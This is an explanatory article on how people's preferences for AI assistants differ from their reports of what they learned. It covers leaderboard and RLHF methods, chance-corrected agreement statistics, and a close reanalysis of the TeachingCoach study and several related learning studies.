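# Preferred assistants and assistants people say they learned from: comparing two human judgements of conversational AI

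## What people are asked when they judge an AI assistant

Conversational AI assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that answer questions and converse in ordinary language. Developers and researchers evaluate them partly by asking people, who usually read answers from two assistants and say which is better. These choices are used to rank assistants publicly and to train new models. Some researchers interested in assistants as teachers also ask people which assistant they learned more from. In *TeachingCoach*, Molnar, Chawla and colleagues (2026) put both questions to university instructors who had tried two chatbots, and the answers agreed only 39% of the time. Interpreting that figure requires knowing what each question measures and how much agreement to expect by chance.

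### One conversation judged three ways

Suppose Dana is studying for a statistics exam and cannot see why a positive result on a fairly accurate medical test can still be more likely wrong than right. She asks two assistants in turn. Assistant A gives her a finished solution: of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease; the test catches 9 of them but also flags about 50 healthy people, so only 9 of the 59 positive results, or about 15%, are correct. Assistant B asks Dana to guess first, then has her fill in the same numbers herself and points out a mistake in one of them. This takes ten minutes, compared with one minute for Assistant A.

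A researcher now asks Dana which assistant she prefers, and she picks A. Her answer is a *preference judgement*, a person's statement of which assistant or answer they like better or would choose. It can reflect anything Dana cares about, including speed, tone, length and how much work she felt like doing that evening.

The researcher then asks which assistant taught her more, and Dana picks B because she remembers working out the numbers. Her answer is a report of *perceived learning*, which is how much a person thinks they learned, or which assistant they think taught them more. It is based only on her impression of the session, even though it sounds closer to a fact about learning than a preference does. She could just as sincerely have picked A, because A's explanation was easy to take in and people can mistake that ease, which psychologists call *fluency*, for learning.

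*Measured learning* is what a person can do afterwards without help, as shown by a test or task. The next day Dana gets a new problem with different numbers and no assistant, and she solves it. Her success doesn't show which assistant helped her, because she used both on the same problem. To compare assistants on measured learning, a researcher has to give different people different assistants, or have each person use one assistant for one topic and the other for a second topic. Dana can answer the preference and perceived-learning questions in a minute at the end of a single sitting, which is one reason researchers collect those answers more readily than test scores.

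Nothing in the three definitions forces the results to line up. Dana might have preferred A, credited B and failed the test.

### Why the wording matters

Questionnaires do not always fit under one heading. In *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*, the LearnLM Team at Google (2025) had educators play students in conversations with two AI tutors and asked them, "In which conversation were you better able to achieve your learning goal?" This is close to a question about perceived learning, though a student's goal may be to get the homework done. Other experts read the same conversations and assessed the tutoring from the outside, answering, among other questions, "Which tutor demonstrated better tutoring?" The team computed one of its rankings from that question alone, so the ranking depends on what the experts took "better tutoring" to mean.

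People are sometimes asked to judge help before they use it. In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) showed people two step-by-step plans for solving a problem and asked which would help them solve it more quickly and accurately. People answered before following either plan, so their answers were predictions. The researchers separately recorded how quickly and accurately people solved the problem with a plan in front of them. This measures how useful the help was, but it is not measured learning in the sense above, because people still had the plan.

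Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator (a person paid to judge answers), emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Asking each annotator twice would not expose these differences, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will look consistent.

In one experiment in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) changed only the question people were asked when comparing clips from a simple driving game. The car loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching the goal. The car can score more points in one clip but make better driving decisions in the other, so two people who agree entirely about the game may still choose different clips, depending on whether they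 think the question is about points or decisions. The researchers argue that such judgements are better understood as survey measurements than as readings of a stable underlying preference.

### From votes to scores, and from votes to training

The best-known public ranking of assistants comes from Arena, a website first called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or presses "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). The designers thought it would be difficult to get so many different people to follow one marking scheme, so they ask only for a comparison and let voters decide what makes an answer better. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast before the models' names appear count towards the ranking.

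Votes become scores through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons that dates from 1952. Each assistant has a score *s*, and the probability that a voter picks assistant A over assistant B depends on the gap between their scores:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_B - s_A}}$$

Equal scores give A a probability of one half. A lead of 0.4 gives A about 60% of the votes, and a lead of 1 gives it about 73%. A computer searches for the scores that make the votes people cast most probable. Two assistants that were never compared directly can still have comparable scores through shared opponents. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding 5 to every score would change no prediction. A high score therefore means that an assistant tends to win comparisons, which it can do even if none of its answers are good.

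The Bradley–Terry formula is also used in training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard method, usually called RLHF. Annotators compare two answers to the same request. Developers then modify a language model to output a single number for any answer, and adjust it until preferred answers tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. The formula converts the gap between two answers' numbers into the probability that one is preferred. The result is a *reward model*, which predicts which answers people would choose. The assistant then produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty if the assistant drifts too far from its starting version.

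Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that developers can achieve the same end without a separate reward model. With this method, *direct preference optimisation*, developers adjust the assistant itself to make each preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one, using the starting version as the baseline.

Under either method, a training example consists of a request, a chosen answer and a rejected answer. It does not include the question the annotator was asked. Suppose a developer gives the same 10,000 pairs of answers to two groups, asking one group which answer they prefer and the other which would teach a beginner more. The training procedure is the same in both cases, but wherever the groups choose differently, it trains the assistant to favour opposite answers. Annotators may also have marked how strongly they preferred an answer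 on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers have often reduced these marks to a plain choice before training the reward model. He also notes that the chosen answer only has to be better than the rejected one, and both can be wrong.

The difference between the two questions would matter little in practice if people nearly always gave the same answer to both. Checking whether they do requires a statistical analysis that is easy to get wrong.

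### Measuring agreement between two questions

The *agreement rate* is the share of people, or of compared pairs, for which the same option comes out ahead on two measures. Calculating it across people requires both measures from each person. When one group states preferences and another takes the test, researchers can only calculate it across pairs, by checking whether the assistant or answer that most of the first group preferred is also the one with which the second group did better.

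Suppose 100 people try assistants A and B. On the preference question, 60 choose A and 40 choose B. On the perceived-learning question the totals are again 60 for A and 40 for B. It is tempting to conclude that people treated the two questions as one, but the totals do not reveal who gave which answer. For that one needs a *cross-tabulation*, a table counting how many people gave each combination of answers. Here are three that all fit the same totals:

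| | Prefer A, credit A | Prefer A, credit B | Prefer B, credit A | Prefer B, credit B | Agreement rate | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most agreement possible | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 1 |
| Answers unrelated | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 | 52% | 0 |
| Least agreement possible | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 20% | −0.67 |

If 60 of 100 participants prefer A and 60 credit A with helping them learn, at least 20 must do both, because only 40 credit B. A study could therefore report that A won 60 to 40 on both questions even if 80 participants chose a different assistant on each. If preference had no bearing on which assistant people credited, 52% would choose the same assistant both times, with 36% choosing A (0.6 × 0.6) and 16% choosing B (0.4 × 0.4).

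*Cohen's kappa* is agreement corrected for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

With the totals above, observed agreement of 76% gives a kappa of (0.76 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa below zero means people agreed with themselves less often than expected by chance.

Correcting for chance matters most when one assistant is far ahead. If A wins by 90 to 10 on both questions, chance alone gives 82% agreement. The lowest rate those totals permit is 80%, which would mean that nobody chose B both times. An agreement rate is therefore difficult to interpret without the totals for each question. Small samples add to the difficulty, since with 40 participants a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way.

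*McNemar's test* instead checks whether switching between A and B tends to go in one direction. The researcher sets aside everyone who gave the same answer twice and compares *b*, the number who preferred A but credited B, with *c*, the number who preferred B but credited A. If switching has no overall direction, each person who switched is equally likely to be in either group, as in a coin toss. The usual statistic is (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*), which would then exceed 3.84 by chance less than 5% of the time. When few people switch, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability directly.

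In a new hypothetical case, 60 of 100 people prefer A, but only 40 say A taught them more. Of the 100, 35 choose A both times, 35 choose B both times, 25 prefer A but credit B with teaching them more, and 5 do the reverse. The statistic is 20² / 30, or 13.3, and chance alone would produce a value at least this large in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The shift towards B on the learning question is real, even though 70% of people give the same answer both times and kappa is 0.42.

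In the earlier example, where A won by 60 to 40 on both questions, *b* and *c* are always equal. With the least possible agreement, both are 40, and McNemar's statistic is zero even though 80 of the 100 people chose differently on the two questions. A result near zero therefore means only that the totals are similar. To find out whether the two questions measure the same thing, a researcher has to look at the cross-tabulation and kappa.

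Even high agreement between the two judgements would not quite show that they measure the same thing. Someone who liked assistant A may say it taught them well only because they liked it. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*, where an overall impression influences a person's answers to separate questions.

### Ties and "neither"

Most questionnaires let people decline to choose, and how researchers treat those answers can change the result a good deal. In this invented example, 100 people could answer "tie" to either question:

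| | Credit A | Credit B | Tie on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer A | 35 | 5 | 10 |
| Prefer B | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Tie on preference | 10 | 5 | 5 |

If "tie" counts as an answer, 60 of the 100 people give the same answer to both questions, compared with 38% expected by chance, and kappa is 0.35. If the researcher drops everyone who answered "tie" to either question, 55 of the remaining 65 people agree across the two questions, which raises the rate to 85% and kappa to 0.68. Both calculations are correct, but the second covers only people who had a definite view on both questions, so a study that drops ties should report how many people it left out. Leaderboards involve a similar choice because the Bradley–Terry formula above covers only wins and losses. They can count a tie as half a win for each side or leave it out.

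"Neither" is a different answer from "tie". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) distinguishes relative votes on Arena, such as "A is better", which only compare the two answers, from absolute votes, such as "both are bad", which mean that even the better answer falls short of some standard the voter has in mind. On a question about learning, people may answer "neither" because both assistants confused them or because they already knew the material. Someone who already knew the material can reasonably prefer A and say that neither assistant taught them anything, but a calculation that treats "neither" as one more category will count this as a disagreement. If 20 people in 100 answer "neither" to the learning question and the preference question has no such option, agreement cannot rise above 80%, even if everyone else gives the same answer to both questions.

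## TeachingCoach: preferred assistant and credited teacher

TeachingCoach is a chatbot that advises university instructors on their own teaching. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame in Indiana built it and had 41 instructors compare it with an ordinary chatbot. More instructors preferred the ordinary chatbot, but more said they had learned something from TeachingCoach. The 39% agreement rate comes from this comparison.

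Many universities have a teaching centre where instructors can discuss a problem with a consultant. Molnar and colleagues wanted to reach instructors who cannot get an appointment when they need one, or who avoid asking because they fear looking unskilled. One member of the team, James Lang, wrote *Small Teaching*, a handbook of modest classroom changes based on research into how people learn. In his slides about the project, *The Small Teaching ChatBot*, Lang (2025) worried that instructors who got their tips from a chatbot would never read the reasoning behind them and so would miss a chance to grow as teachers.

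Lang also recorded five of his own consultations, which lasted 30 to 45 minutes. The instructor did between half and three-quarters of the talking, and Lang spent about half of his share asking questions. He found that the slow pace gave both people time to think, and that most instructors began to propose solutions themselves.

### How TeachingCoach conducts a conversation

TeachingCoach follows three steps that the researchers took from Carnegie Mellon University's teaching centre: identify the problem, explore reasons for it, and develop strategies. If an instructor says that students won't speak in seminars, the chatbot first asks when this happens and what the instructor has tried. It then explores possible causes, such as students not having done the reading or fearing a wrong answer. Finally, it suggests a strategy, such as two minutes of silent writing before each discussion, and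 helps the instructor plan it.

To teach a language model this pattern, the researchers generated artificial conversations, because real ones are private and hard to collect. Experts first drew 36 rules of good teaching from *Small Teaching* and its companion book on online courses. The researchers then used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, to invent instructors whose teaching problems each involved breaking one of the rules, and to write conversations of 20 or 30 turns between these instructors and a consultant. Human experts reviewed the conversations and removed any that were repetitive or inconsistent or gave bad advice, which left about 406,000 training examples.

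The researchers used these to fine-tune LLaMA-2-13B-Chat, a 2023 model from Meta with 13 billion adjustable numbers. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. Each of the consultant's replies came with a label for the step it belonged to, and the model had to produce the label before the reply. Training minimised this quantity:

$$-\sum_{\text{replies}} \log P(\text{step label and reply} \mid \text{conversation so far})$$

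Here *P* is the probability the model assigns to an example's label and reply, given everything said before them, and the sum runs over all the consultant's replies. The sum is large when these probabilities are low, so reducing it trains the model to recognise which step a conversation has reached and to reply as the consultant did. Unlike RLHF, this stage uses no preference judgements, so what the model learns does not depend on whether instructors enjoy talking to a consultant.

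### What teaching experts thought of it

The researchers asked teaching experts to rate 200 conversations produced by TeachingCoach and by GPT-4o, which had received no special training. The experts scored each turn from 1 (poor) to 3 (strong) on four qualities:

| | GPT-4o | TeachingCoach |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 2.01 | 2.62 |
| Respectful tone | 1.99 | 2.55 |
| Encouraging reflection and reasoning | 1.68 | 2.59 |
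| Acknowledging what the instructor said | 1.85 | 2.56 |

TeachingCoach scored higher on all four qualities, with the largest gap on encouraging reflection. The researchers had trained it to encourage reflection, so the result is good evidence that the training worked. It is weaker evidence that instructors are better off, because none of the four qualities covers how quickly an instructor gets a usable suggestion or how many suggestions there are to choose from. The comparison model is also given as GPT-4o in the paper's account of the ratings but as the smaller GPT-4o mini in its abstract.

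The same group had found a similar pattern in an earlier study, *Building Scaffolding Dialogue Data with LLM-Simulated Novices* (Chen, Molnar and colleagues, 2025). Eighteen experienced teaching consultants advised novice instructors played by a language model. The group used the 123 resulting conversations as examples for generating 1,415 artificial ones, and fine-tuned a smaller LLaMA on those. Two raters then scored 220 conversations without knowing which model had produced each. Their scores agreed reasonably well, with a weighted kappa (which counts near misses as partial agreement) of 0.65 for the fine-tuned model and 0.53 for GPT-4o.

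The fine-tuned model again beat GPT-4o on every quality. The researchers criticised GPT-4o for weak questions, generic praise, a condescending tone and a tendency to overwhelm novices with suggestions. But instructors who tried such a chatbot themselves liked getting a long list of suggestions.

### Forty-one instructors try both

In August 2025 the researchers used public posts to recruit 22 faculty members and 19 teaching assistants or other teaching staff from US research universities, community colleges and liberal arts colleges. Each participant chose a current teaching problem and discussed it with TeachingCoach and GPT-4o mini, in counterbalanced order, for up to 10 minutes each. Participants knew there were two versions, but not how they differed. GPT-4o mini had instructions to act as an experienced teaching expert and received background information about the instructor, but its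 instructions did not mention the three steps.

The researchers then interviewed each person for 15 minutes about their preferences, the differences they had noticed, what they had learned that they would change or use in their next class, and how they had learned it. From the answers, two researchers classified each person as crediting GPT-4o mini, TeachingCoach or both, or as unclear. The figures for learning therefore depend on how the researchers interpreted open answers. A direct question about which chatbot had taught people more might have produced different totals.

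Molnar and colleagues describe the result as "perceived recall" in one sentence and as learning in the next. The interview question allows both descriptions, because instructors could name low-stakes quizzes whether a chatbot had introduced them to the idea or reminded them of something they had known for years. The answers are reports of perceived learning in a loose sense, since they show where people thought a useful idea came from. The study did not measure learning, for instance by checking what the instructors could explain a week later or whether they changed anything in class.

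The paper reports that 21 people preferred GPT-4o mini and 13 preferred TeachingCoach, while 18 credited TeachingCoach with their learning and 13 credited GPT-4o mini. The team's full count of the interviews shows how the answers combined:

| | Credited GPT-4o mini | Credited TeachingCoach | Both or unsure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred GPT-4o mini | 7 | 8 | 6 | 21 |
| Preferred TeachingCoach | 2 | 8 | 3 | 13 |
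| Both or unsure | 4 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 18 | 10 | 41 |

The 39% agreement rate represents 16 of 41 people: 7 chose GPT-4o mini both times, 8 chose TeachingCoach both times, and 1 was in the "both or unsure" category both times. It is doubtful that the last person's answers agree, because liking the chatbots equally is not the same as being unable to say where an idea came from.

Without the table, the published 39% could equally have meant 12 of the 31 people who credited a single chatbot. Kappa would then have been about −0.2, and 12 or 13 people would have preferred GPT-4o mini but credited TeachingCoach, whereas the table shows that 8 did.

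### How low is 39%?

The researchers did not report kappa or test whether chance could explain these results. The figures below are a recalculation from their counts.

If preference had no bearing on which chatbot people credited, the totals alone would produce this much agreement:

$$\frac{21 \times 13 + 13 \times 18 + 7 \times 10}{41^2} = 34\%$$

The observed 39% is barely higher, and kappa is 0.07. Leaving out everyone in a "both or unsure" category changes the picture considerably:

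| Recalculated from the counts | People | Same answer | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Both or unsure" counts as an answer | 41 | 16 (39%) | 34% | 0.07 |
| Only people who named one chatbot each time | 25 | 15 (60%) | 47% | 0.24 |

Reporting that the two judgements agreed for 60% of people with a definite view (15 of 25) would be as accurate as the published 39% (16 of 41), but would sound far less striking. Both figures are imprecise because so few people took part. The 95% interval, which is the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample, runs from about 41% to 77% for the 60% figure and from about 26% to 54% for the 39% figure. Both ranges include the rate expected by chance, so the two judgements could be unrelated among instructors generally, but they could also be moderately related.

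The evidence for the reversal between the totals is weaker. Of the 34 people with a clear preference, 21 chose GPT-4o mini, and 34 coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven about 23% of the time. For the 18 to 13 split on learning, the figure is 47%. McNemar's test uses only the people who preferred one chatbot and credited the other. Eight preferred GPT-4o mini but credited TeachingCoach, and two did the opposite, a split at least as uneven as chance would give 11% of the time. Including people who moved into or out of "both or unsure" gives 16 shifts towards TeachingCoach and 9 away from it, which doesn't strengthen the evidence (23%). Another 41 instructors might well prefer and credit the same chatbot overall.

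The low agreement between individual answers is better supported than the reversal. If the two questions were interchangeable, almost everyone should have named the same chatbot twice, but the upper limit for the share who did is 77%, even by the more generous calculation. Some of the disagreement may still be noise. The researchers classified spoken answers by hand and did not ask anyone the same question twice to check consistency.

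Most of the mismatch came from people who preferred GPT-4o mini. Only 7 of these 21 credited it with what they had learned, while 8 of the 13 who preferred TeachingCoach credited TeachingCoach. Those who preferred GPT-4o mini showed little sign of a strong halo effect, which would have led them to credit the chatbot they liked. The groups are too small to say whether they really differ.

### Speed and breadth against guided reflection

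In the interviews, people valued GPT-4o mini for quickly giving them a wide range of strategies to choose from, although some felt overwhelmed. They said using TeachingCoach was more like talking to a human consultant. It asked follow-up questions that made them examine their own teaching, and it kept to a narrower set of classroom practices. Some found this slow, particularly when they wanted an answer straight away.

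In logs of 39 participants' conversations, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of about 1,840 words per person, in replies of roughly 430 words. At an ordinary reading speed of 240 words a minute, reading all of it would take nearly eight of the ten minutes. TeachingCoach wrote about 450 words per person, in replies of around 45 words. People sent TeachingCoach an average of 10 messages, compared with 4 for GPT-4o mini, and typed about two-thirds more words.

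One instructor's students kept confusing overall benefit, in the utilitarian sense, with economic benefit. GPT-4o mini immediately offered seven strategies, from defining the terms to role-play. When the instructor asked which was best, it recommended case studies and explained why. TeachingCoach began by suggesting that the instructor's peer review process might lack structure, which had little to do with the problem, and asked how the instructor was handling it. After TeachingCoach asked another question, the instructor suggested that students might need explicit examples of what counts as a benefit. Lang had seen much the same in his own consultations, where people worked towards a solution by talking. TeachingCoach agreed with the instructor but moved on to quizzes and to mixing topics from different weeks, and the instructor had to steer it back.

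Given this example, the researchers' description of TeachingCoach as "focused" seems a little generous. In an analysis of the logs, about 64% of the content of TeachingCoach conversations fell under a single theme centred on class discussion and recall practice, compared with 3% for GPT-4o mini. This narrow range can help instructors whose problems fall within it, but others may get the same few recommendations whatever their problem.

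The instructors also rated each chatbot right after using it, on qualities similar to those the experts had rated and on how practical its suggestions were. Average ratings for both chatbots were between 2.4 and 2.7 out of 3. The only statistically significant difference was on practical suggestions, where GPT-4o mini scored higher. The experts' ratings had differed by 0.91 points on encouraging reflection, but the instructors' ratings showed no clear difference. Experts reading many conversations may notice good questioning more readily than instructors trying to solve a problem in ten minutes.

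More people credited TeachingCoach when asked what they would use in their next class, which is odd given those ratings. They may have remembered ideas better after working on them over several messages, whereas a list of seven strategies gave them little reason to dwell on any one. The study was not designed to test this. One participant suspected a different effect, that seeing a long list makes people feel they know more. This resembles the mistake people make with fluency, and it would have inflated the credit given to GPT-4o mini.

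Preferences also varied with experience. Instructors with at least three years of teaching experience tended to find GPT-4o mini's suggestions more practical, while newer instructors had no consistent preference. A month before the study, Lang predicted something similar. He thought expert teachers who also used AI heavily would gain little from the project's chatbot beyond what general tools already gave them, and that people who knew less about AI might benefit. However, newer and more experienced instructors differed on only one of the five ratings, and teaching experience is not the same as experience with AI.

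### Other explanations for the split

The ten-minute limit may have favoured GPT-4o mini, which could give most of its advice in one reply, while TeachingCoach had to ask questions first. Ten messages from the instructor and ten replies make 20 turns, about the length of the shorter conversations TeachingCoach was trained on. Many participants probably reached the strategy step with little time left to develop a plan. Lang's human consultations took three or four times as long, and he made his recommendations in stages, starting with something simple. With half an hour, more people might have preferred TeachingCoach, or they might have become more impatient with it.

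Using both chatbots for the same problem also makes credit harder to assign. An instructor might get an idea from GPT-4o mini's list, then discuss it with TeachingCoach and remember it as coming from that conversation. Counterbalancing prevents one chatbot from always going second, but it cannot show where any particular idea came from.

Besides using questions differently, the two chatbots also ran on different models, had different training and wrote replies of very different lengths. *Guardrails or Roadblocks?* (Eastwood, Denny and colleagues, 2026) kept the model the same and varied its instructions. In the study, 132 students on an introductory Python course at a US university wrote one short program and repaired two faulty ones with help from GPT-4o. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four versions of the assistant. Two versions only asked guiding questions, and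 two gave brief explanations without writing out a full solution. Within each pair, one version received the problem and the student's current code along with the chat, while the other received only the chat.

Students gave the lowest ratings to the version that asked questions and could see their code. When asked whether it had helped them complete the tasks, they rated it 3.5 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.1 to 4.3 for the other three versions. Chance would produce differences this large in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments. The version that asked questions without seeing the code scored 4.1, so a dislike of questions alone doesn't explain the low rating. Students may have found it more irritating to be questioned by an assistant that could already see the mistake.

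The students who rated their assistant lowest also showed no better understanding than the others. After finishing, every student had to find the error in one of the faulty programs again and explain how to fix it. The group whose assistant asked questions and could see their code had the smallest share of fully correct explanations, although the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. The test was limited because it covered a single problem that nearly all the students had just solved, but it still counts against assuming that an assistant people find less helpful must be teaching them more.

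Eastwood and colleagues also describe an experiment by Tran and colleagues whose results were more favourable to questioning. Slower conversations built around questions led to larger learning gains, especially among students who knew less to begin with. Faster conversations gave more advanced students an early advantage, but those students retained less. The best style may therefore depend on what someone already knows and how long they need to remember the new material, and the TeachingCoach study could not examine either factor.

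Molnar and colleagues propose combining the two styles. A chatbot could open with a few short suggestions and start asking questions when the instructor wants to go further, or it could let the instructor choose between quick ideas and guided reflection. Some participants asked for something in between. Much of what people disliked seems avoidable, since a quick answer does not have to be 430 words long and a chatbot can also ask good questions after making a suggestion.

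## Enjoyment and credited learning in four smaller studies

In a single sample of 41 instructors, Molnar and colleagues found that more preferred one chatbot but more credited the other with what they learned. Other researchers have asked learners similar pairs of questions. The answers to the two questions also differed among adults practising English and, less clearly, among students watching video lessons. School students who compared ChatGPT with two alternatives favoured it on both questions. A study of coaching chatbots helps to explain why people resent some assistants that ask questions and like others. None of these researchers published a cross-tabulation, so readers can only infer from the totals how many people answered the two questions differently.

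### Being corrected and being rephrased

Language learners need to hear about their mistakes but often dislike it. *AI Twin* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways for a program to handle mistakes in spoken English. Twenty South Korean adults, most of them at an intermediate level, role-played short everyday conversations with the program. Each learner tried all three versions in random order, in a session of about an hour.

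With explicit correction, learners read a list of errors and better phrasings after each thing they said. In the other two versions, a language model reworded the learner's sentence, a synthetic voice spoke it, and the conversation carried on. A learner who asked for "one hot latte... medium size" might hear "Can I have a medium hot latte?" One version, AI Proxy, used a neutral American voice, and the other, AI Twin, used a clone of the learner's own voice made from a 30-second recording. The researchers reasoned that people try harder when they can vividly imagine themselves speaking well.

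In interviews afterwards, the researchers asked which version best supported learning and which one people would actually choose to use:

| | Explicit correction | AI Twin | AI Proxy or no clear choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best supported learning | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Would choose to use | 6 | 10 | 4 |

These totals don't show how many people gave the same answer to both questions. At most 17 of the 20 can have done so (6 naming explicit correction, 9 the Twin and 2 something else), but the same totals could arise if nobody did, so the agreement rate could be anywhere from 0% to 85%. Park and colleagues report that the answers did not always match, but they don't say how often they differed. The lead of 10 to 6 is also not firm evidence that learners generally would choose the Twin over explicit correction, since 16 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

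The difference in how people felt is much clearer. Emotional engagement, measured by a questionnaire about enjoyment, interest and anxiety, averaged 4.03 out of 6 for explicit correction, 4.77 for the Proxy and 4.83 for the Twin. Chance would produce differences this large about twice in 10,000 such experiments. The Twin and the Proxy scored almost the same, so the benefit seems to come from rephrasing rather than the cloned voice. Even so, 13 of the 20 learners named the Twin as the most motivating version. At least 3 of those 13 would choose something else to use, and at least 4 of them did not think the Twin supported learning best.

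Learners' reasons help explain this. One said that seeing every mistake listed hurt, as if someone beside them kept telling them they were wrong. Rephrasing felt kinder, but some learners couldn't tell what their mistake had been, and one simply accepted the new sentences and moved on. Language teachers know this problem well. Students often take a teacher's rewording as a sign that they were understood. Learners also reported participating more carefully with explicit correction than with the Twin (4.15 against 3.40). Hearing their own voice speak good English gave one person "a kind of unwarranted confidence", which sounds like mistaking fluency for learning.

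Some of the support for explicit correction may have come from its explanations being in Korean, which less proficient learners appreciated. Only one of the five basic-level learners preferred the Twin, while both of the most advanced learners did. The researchers assigned no material to learn and gave no test, so nobody knows whether the people who credited explicit correction were right.

### The most enjoyable lesson and the most effective one

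The second split comes from lessons that students could only watch. Kumoi, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *A Semi-Automated System for Generating Dialogue-Based TTS Lessons Using Large Language Models*, showed three videos to 245 first-year students at a Japanese high school. A recorded teacher narrated the May lesson. A language model wrote the scripts for the June and July lessons, and teachers checked and corrected them. One synthetic voice narrated the June lesson, while two presented the July lesson as a dialogue between an expert and a novice. The novice asked naive questions and restated the answers, and the expert confirmed or extended them.

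After the July lesson, students picked the most enjoyable format and the one they thought had taught them most effectively:

| | Teacher's voice | One synthetic voice | Two voices in dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most enjoyable | 15.6% | 17.5% | 66.9% |
| Most effective | 34.0% | 18.7% | 47.3% |

Students chose the dialogue most often on both questions, but its lead was much smaller on effectiveness. The percentages correspond to 103 of 154 answers about enjoyment and 71 of 150 about effectiveness, so at least 32 of the 103 students who enjoyed the dialogue most did not name it as the most effective. The teacher's recording gained the most, with 24 votes for enjoyment and 51 for effectiveness. Students may have expected more from a human teacher. In their comments, they praised the recorded teacher for responding to the moment, which a recording cannot do.

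When students rated lessons separately, the dialogue's advantage on learning nearly disappeared. Their average score on three questions about how much they felt they had learned was 3.49 out of 5 after the June lesson and 3.60 after the July one, a difference that chance could explain. After the dialogue, students were slightly more confident that they had understood the main content and could explain it to a friend, but they found the audio harder to listen to, partly because the synthetic voices changed from slide to slide.

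Students favoured the dialogue over the single synthetic voice by 71 to 28 when choosing the more effective format, yet rated the two lessons about equally for learning. Many may have had only a slight preference, which counts as much as a strong one when students choose between formats. In the same July questionnaire, they rated all three videos for interest, concentration, ease of understanding and overall quality, and neither synthetic lesson differed from the teacher's by more than 0.1 points on average.

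Timing may also have affected the students' choices, because they chose just after watching the dialogue, a month after the single-voice lesson and two months after the teacher's. The single-voice lesson was also 42 minutes long, nearly twice the length of the others, and each video taught a different subject. The results show fairly well that students distinguish enjoying a lesson from learning from it. They are poor evidence that dialogue improves either, and Kumoi and colleagues decline to draw that conclusion.

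### When one tool wins on both questions

In a study of computer science students at three US high schools, the answers about enjoyment and learning hardly differed. For *Investigating Conversational Agents to Support Secondary School Students Learning Computer Science Principles*, Frazier, Damevski and Pollock (2026) gave 45 students aged 14 to 17 two research tasks. One was to find out how two methods of searching a list work and when to use each, and the other was to explain how to share reusable code with friends. Students had up to 15 minutes per task and wrote a paragraph at the end of each.

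Every student used Aida, a chatbot the researchers had built, for one task. For the other, 22 students used ChatGPT and 23 used Google Search. Aida chose its replies from a prepared set and followed a teaching pattern from the course: it opened with a question, discussed examples and gave the formal definition last. ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5, because the researchers collected their data in May 2023. Afterwards, students said which tool they had learned more from and which they had enjoyed more:

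| | ChatGPT | Google Search | Aida | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned more | 40% | 31% | 16% | 13% |
| Enjoyed more | 42% | 29% | 13% | 16% |

The percentages understate ChatGPT's lead, because fewer than half the students had used it. If students chose only between tools they had tried, 18 of the 22 ChatGPT users said they learned more from it and 19 enjoyed it more. At least 15 of the 22 must then have chosen it for both, since 18 and 19 add up to 15 more than 22. Unlike the totals for the English learners, these totals guarantee substantial agreement between the two judgements, at least within this group.

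This agreement has several possible explanations. ChatGPT may have been both more pleasant and more informative. When students used ChatGPT, their paragraphs covered 48% of the points the researchers were looking for, compared with 33% with Aida, and were about equally accurate. But students had the tool's answers in front of them as they wrote, and some copied them, so the paragraphs do not measure learning. Their classes had also probably covered both topics already. Some students may have taken "learned more" to mean "got more information". There may also have been a halo effect, particularly because ChatGPT was so famous that spring.

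### Questions people accept and questions they resent

Aida's low scores may reflect how poorly it understood students, as well as a dislike of being questioned. Students agreed that it asked too many questions, at an average of 3.58 out of 5, compared with 1.32 for ChatGPT. But they also gave it only 2.71 for understanding what they said, against 4.36 for ChatGPT. One student described answering as well as they could and getting nearly the same question back. Others liked having to think and said that Aida felt like an online teacher. Because Aida's replies were prepared in advance, it often couldn't make use of students' answers, which made its questions hard to value.

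*Substance over Style* (Srinivas, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a study from Google, compared five agents that all ran on the same language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the effects of asking questions can be separated from those of poor comprehension. Thirty-one people discussed a personal goal, such as sleeping better or spending less time on their phones, with each agent in turn. The *directive* agent had only a short instruction to act as a health assistant and tended to offer solutions straight away. Two *interrogative* agents gathered information at length before recommending anything. Two *facilitative* agents also asked about the person's situation, but they were better at moving on to advice and at ending the conversation.

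The last two styles differed by a few extra steps. After each message from the user, the model answered several yes-or-no questions to decide what to do next. In both styles, one question was whether it had enough information about the user's goal, limits and preferences to make a recommendation. An interrogative agent also checked whether the user's last answer was vague or contradictory, and if so, it could return to asking questions. A facilitative agent instead checked whether the conversation had reached a good conclusion, and if so, it summarised the plan and ended the conversation.

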